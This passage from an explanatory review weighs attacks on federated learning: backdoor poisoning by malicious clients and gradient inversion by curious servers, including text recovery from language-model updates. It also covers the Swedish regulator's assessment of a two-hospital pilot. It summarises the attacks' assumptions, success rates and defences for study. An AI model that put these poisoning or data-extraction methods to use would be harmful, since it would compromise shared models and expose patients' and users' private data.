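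| Split trigger (Xie and colleagues) | Four clients | Data, and the update in the single-shot version | One piece of the trigger each | 4 clients | All four in every attack round, or one after another |
| A3FL and IBA, as Dao and colleagues tested them | Client | Data, training, trigger | The current global model | 10 of 100 clients | Random selection for 300 rounds |
| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | Nothing | One client's gradient, usually the labels | Best with 1 image | 1 step |
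| Matching with normalisation statistics (Yin and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | Nothing | Also the batch's means and variances | Up to 48 images | 1 step |
| SPEAR++ (Bakarsky and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | Nothing | One client's gradient from a fully connected network | 65 to 150 samples, depending on width | 1 step, or 75 at a low learning rate |
| DAGER (Petrov and colleagues) | Honest-but-curious server | Nothing | One client's gradient | 32 sentences on GPT-2, 128 on LLaMa-2 7B | 1 step, or several at a low learning rate |
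| Sentence recovery (Shrikanth and colleagues) | Curious client | Its own update | Two successive global models | 128 short sentences from all clients | 1 step |
| Trap weights (Boenisch and colleagues) | Malicious server | First-layer weights | Roughly what clients' images look like | 100 images | 1 step |
| LOKI | Malicious server | The model each client receives | Only the sum of the updates | Hundreds of clients at once | One round of FedAvg |

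Most backdoor attacks assume that the attacker can take part in training whenever it needs to. Most gradient inversion attacks assume that the attacker can see one client's update before it is combined with others, and that the client computed that update in a single step.

### How often the server picks an attacker

If a server draws m of N clients at random and k of the N are malicious, it picks km/N malicious clients per round on average. With 100,000 clients, 100 per round and 10 attackers, the average is 0.01, so an attacker is picked in about one round in 100. Two attackers are picked in the same round about once in 22,000 rounds, and four about once in five billion.

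A backdoor's lifespan greatly affects how often it works. If a backdoor keeps working for L rounds after each malicious update, and the server picks an attacker with probability p in any round, the backdoor works in a share 1 − (1 − p)^L of all rounds. At p = 0.01, that share is 10% for the 11-round lifespan Zhang and colleagues measured without their mask, 49% for the 67 rounds they measured with it, and practically 100% for the 1,106 rounds of Chameleon's best result.

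This calculation is too favorable to the attacker, because those lifespans followed long phases with a malicious update in every round. A single unscaled update leaves a much weaker backdoor, or none. Scaling makes up for rare participation, but in tests by Dao and colleagues, a limit on update length reduced the success of scaled single-round attacks to almost nothing. An attacker in a large federation with such a limit therefore needs to control more clients. In the example, it needs 1,000 of the 100,000 clients to have one selected per round on average.

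Researchers often place attackers in the round, as in the original split-trigger experiments, instead of leaving their selection to chance. Lian and colleagues found that a later version forced four attackers into rounds of ten. If the server drew ten clients at random from 100 that included four attackers, it would select all four about once in 18,700 rounds. Most of the 19 studies in their review report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many malicious updates the server received, although the second number determines the attack's strength. Twelve report no period of only honest training after the attack, so they cannot show whether the backdoor lasts.

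Forced participation is a poor assumption for phones but a reasonable one for hospitals. In a network of seven hospitals that all train in every round, a dishonest hospital can attack in any round without having to be selected.

### How many clients the attacker controls

The same percentage can describe very different attackers. Dao and colleagues gave their attacker 10% of the clients, and several studies in the review by Lian and colleagues used 10 or 20%. An attacker with 10% of the clients controls one bank in a federation of ten banks, but 100,000 phones in a federation of a million. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gave a million as the low end of its range for cross-device training in 2019.

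Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues made this objection to poisoning research in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), which re-evaluated attacks on production systems. Valadi and colleagues summarise it as finding that several attacks previously reported as highly effective did much less damage under realistic training settings and deployment constraints. The study concentrated on poisoning that lowers general accuracy. Such an attack has to outweigh honest clients on the inputs they hold most of, so a tiny share of malicious clients is unlikely to succeed. Backdoors on rare inputs face less opposition from honest clients. Wang and colleagues had already planted them with 0.5 to 1% of the clients, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reached an average ASR of 50% on word prediction with 0.01%, using scaled updates with no limit on their length.

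Later backdoor research did not generally move to smaller shares. BackFed, for example, uses 10%. Later work did relax the assumption that all malicious clients train on the same poisoned images, which had favoured Neurotoxin and Chameleon. An attacker can easily share a dataset once, but coordinating from round to round is harder. Lian and colleagues note that this coordination requires the malicious clients to participate together and to have a side channel between them.

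The last main assumption of backdoor attacks is that the model has nearly converged. Backdoors planted late in training tend to last, whereas gradient matching works best on a model that has hardly trained. A client cannot choose when the server picks it, but a curious server sees every round, including the early ones.

### What the server has to know

The attacks by a server rest on assumptions about knowledge. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, ranked these by how hard they are to satisfy (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey):

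- Level 0: the gradient, the model, the size of the inputs and the number of samples.
- Level 1: general facts about the data, such as that neighbouring pixels are similar.
- Level 2: the distribution of the client's data, which the attacker needs to train a generator.
- Level 3: the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes.
- Level 4: the batch's normalisation statistics.
- Level 5: the power to alter the model or the protocol.

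They regard levels 0 and 1 as easy to satisfy and levels 2 to 4 as strong assumptions. They consider level 5 excessive because clients could notice the alteration.

The ranking is debatable in two places. Du and colleagues write that the server typically does not know the training settings of level 3, but in standard FedAvg the server sends those settings to clients with the model. Level 0 includes the individual gradient, which secure aggregation hides, so an attacker cannot meet even the easiest level in a federation that uses secure aggregation.

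Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that the attack of Geiping and colleagues implicitly relied on knowing the batch's normalisation statistics and its labels, and that it became much weaker without them. Labels are now a minor obstacle, since Fan and colleagues recovered 92% of them in batches of 128. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that existing attacks were impractical when clients update the normalisation statistics during training, and presented a new attack that worked in that setting. According to Valadi and colleagues, the new attack's reconstructions of medical images depend heavily on knowing the typical structure of such images, and the method does not readily carry over to ordinary photographs.

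A second survey from 2025, *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. Valadi and colleagues conclude from it that newer attacks still use the original matching objective and differ mainly in their assumptions. If so, a better published result may reflect an easier setting for the attacker rather than a better method, so a reader has to compare the settings before comparing the scores.

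### What happened when the assumptions went

Du and colleagues also tested attacks by an honest-but-curious server in increasingly realistic settings. They measured perceptual difference with LPIPS and counted anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

Reconstructions got much worse as the client took more local steps. When a client trained on four CIFAR-10 images at once, the pixel search reached an LPIPS (lower is closer to the original) of 0.02 after one step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. The LPIPS of an attack with a pretrained generator rose from 0.08 to 0.20.

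In a further test, the client split its data into mini-batches. After ten mini-batches, the pixel search scored 0.143 when the attacker knew the training settings and 0.145 when it did not. Guo and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from simulating the client's training, but in both studies the reconstructions were poor either way. Ten steps is also a small number, since a client with 5,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 100 steps in one pass over its data.

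Attack success also depended on the stage of training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers repeatedly over 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. With VGG-11, a convolutional network, the PSNR of the reconstructed images stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds, and the other models also leaked mainly in the early rounds. In tests with a single gradient step, the attacks worked well for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and poorly for larger images or batches.

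Some reconstructions also lost the private details. Reconstructed clocks had the right outline but showed the wrong time, and numbers and text in photographs disappeared. Similarity scores averaged over the whole image barely reflect these losses, which suggests that the usual metrics overstate the harm for pictures of documents or screens.

Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Their data support the first two words for gradient matching on images. A few of their own results point the other way:

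- The 0.1 cut-off is strict. Dimitrov and colleagues, using larger photographs, still described reconstructions with an LPIPS of 0.36 as approximate copies. The tests show that quality falls with each added step, but not exactly where the danger ends.
- On GoogleNet, matching only the gradient of one early block, which holds 2.27% of the parameters, gave an LPIPS of 0.09, against 0.20 for the full gradient. The full attack had therefore failed in its search and not for lack of information, and a patient server is free to try each block.
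- Two-bit quantisation, which rounds every gradient entry to one of a few values, stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 and cost at most 5% in accuracy. The line for acceptable accuracy in these tests, however, allowed a loss of up to 30%.

Clipping, the standard brake on scaled backdoor updates, had almost no effect on reconstruction, even when it was tight enough to damage accuracy.

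The survey's conclusions apply poorly to exact recovery. It states that an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct only a single image from shallow models by solving equations. SPEAR had already recovered whole batches from fully connected networks in 2024, and SPEAR++ and the successive subtraction of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have since raised the batch size to 100 or more. The survey also rates the threat to language models as limited, partly because models that generate text compute their gradients word by word. Shrikanth and colleagues used that property to extract information, since the gradient for each next word shows which text it followed.

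### Phones and hospitals

Most of the assumptions behind backdoor attacks don't hold for phone keyboards. A given phone will probably take part at most once, the attacker controls only a small share of the phones, and each update is one of hundreds or thousands. The greater danger is what the company running the server can see. Suppose 100 phones each train a model the size of GPT-2 on 32 sentences of 12 tokens. One phone's update covers 384 tokens, half of the model's hidden dimension of 768, and DAGER can easily recover that many if the phone takes few steps at a low learning rate. The sum over all phones covers 38,400 tokens, 50 times the hidden dimension, and even the attack of Shrikanth and colleagues recovers almost nothing from it. The privacy risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether the server sees individual updates.

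Hospital networks come much closer to the published settings. They have few members, who take part in every round and usually agree on the training settings beforehand, so each has level 3 knowledge. Many of these networks are still trials. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* (2026) reports that seven hospitals have begun testing the DataTools4Heart platform on real clinical data. If seven hospitals trained one model and weighted their updates equally, one dishonest hospital would supply 14% of every average, a larger share than the attackers had in BackFed.

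The type of model can matter more for gradient inversion than the type of federation. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Danish and Norwegian registry data. A logistic regression is a single neuron, so one gradient over a large group of patients contains only one weighted sum of their records. The exact attacks need hundreds of neurons to recover individual records from such sums, which a fully connected network trained on the same tables would provide.

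### The Swedish hospital pilot

The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) had to decide what such attacks mean in law when it advised two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, in autumn 2022. The providers wanted to train a joint model that predicts whether a heart-failure patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Each would train on variables such as sex, age and length of stay and send its weights to a central server, which would combine them and return the result. The project used no real patient data. IMY published its assessment as *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

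IMY concluded that the local weights might "remember" patients, and that each provider could be disclosing personal data to the other. Researchers including Valadi and colleagues have since described the case as an example of gradient inversion, but IMY's report names two other attacks, both of which start from the finished global model and the attacker's own patient records.

In a membership inference attack, one provider trains a second model to tell records that were in the training data from records that were not. It then tests invented patient records and discards any that match its own patients. If the second model flags one of the rest as training data, this might reveal that a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB has heart failure. In a model inversion attack, the provider changes the values of a random record until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then assumes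 the result describes a real patient. This inference is weak because a model that has learned general patterns also gives high scores to typical patients it has never seen.

The report does not mention a more direct route. With two participants and equal weights, either provider can work out the other's local model in every round. If its own value for a parameter is 0.7 and the combined value is 0.6, the other's must be 0.5. It can then apply the attacks on fully connected networks to the recovered updates, although several local passes would make it harder to recover the training data exactly.

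The providers estimated that an attack would require intent, specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks of work. IMY called it "possible, albeit cumbersome", which was enough to raise the question of disclosure. Any disclosure needs a legal basis. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and IMY did not examine whether an exception applied. It limited its conclusion to this set-up and suggested exploring simpler models, less overfitting and differential privacy.

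According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result. They are not neutral, since several work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, and one works at AI Sweden, which supported the pilot. IMY's report does not cover what happened to the project afterwards.

The 2023 article *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* took up the regulator's concerns and tested differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers. It found the encryption promising. However, encryption hides the updates from the server, and the attacker IMY was concerned about is the other hospital, which has to decrypt the shared model to use it. Differential privacy addresses that attacker directly.

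Valadi and colleagues write that the Swedish position has since shifted towards treating federated learning as a means of responsible data sharing. Their source is a government inquiry, *SOU 2026:44* (2026), not the regulator. The inquiry classifies privacy-enhancing technologies, including federated learning, as safeguards under data protection law, and reports that IMY has done the same. IMY's own statements have also become more favourable. In its account of 2020–2024, it asked for more work on such techniques and for clear guidance to reduce regulatory uncertainty, and IMY (2026) told participants in another trial that using them is good. The legal obstacle of 2023 remains. The inquiry stresses that the techniques create no right to share data, which must come from other legislation such as the secrecy act.

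### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Researchers who assume a strong attacker follow normal practice in security, where a system counts as safe only if it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. The history of gradient inversion supports this choice. Later attacks have removed requirements that once looked essential, including known labels, small batches in fully connected networks and an attacker at the server, since a participating client can now recover other clients' text. Someone who stored an update in 2021 can also attack it with the methods of 2026. A defence tested only against weak attackers may fail against later ones, as gradient pruning did.

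Exaggerating the risk also does harm. The Swedish inquiry estimates that better data sharing could be worth 30 to 80 billion kronor a year to the country, of which 10 to 40 billion depends directly on privacy-enhancing technologies of all kinds. A hospital that abandons a joint model because of an attack that works only on untrained networks and single images loses the benefit without gaining any protection. Valadi and colleagues warn against "over-fear or false reassurance" and acknowledge that their results on images may not transfer to tabular data like that in the Swedish pilot.

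Much of this dispute concerns two different questions. A worst-case test shows what an attacker could do if every condition were favourable, and a regulator who must rule out disclosure has reason to ask for one. A realistic test estimates how much a particular federation leaks, which its members need to know when choosing a model, batch size and noise level. The Swedish assessment describes how the attacks would work and how long they might take, but gives no success rate. The two providers could have measured one by training the model on synthetic patient records and letting one team spend the estimated weeks trying to recover the other's records.
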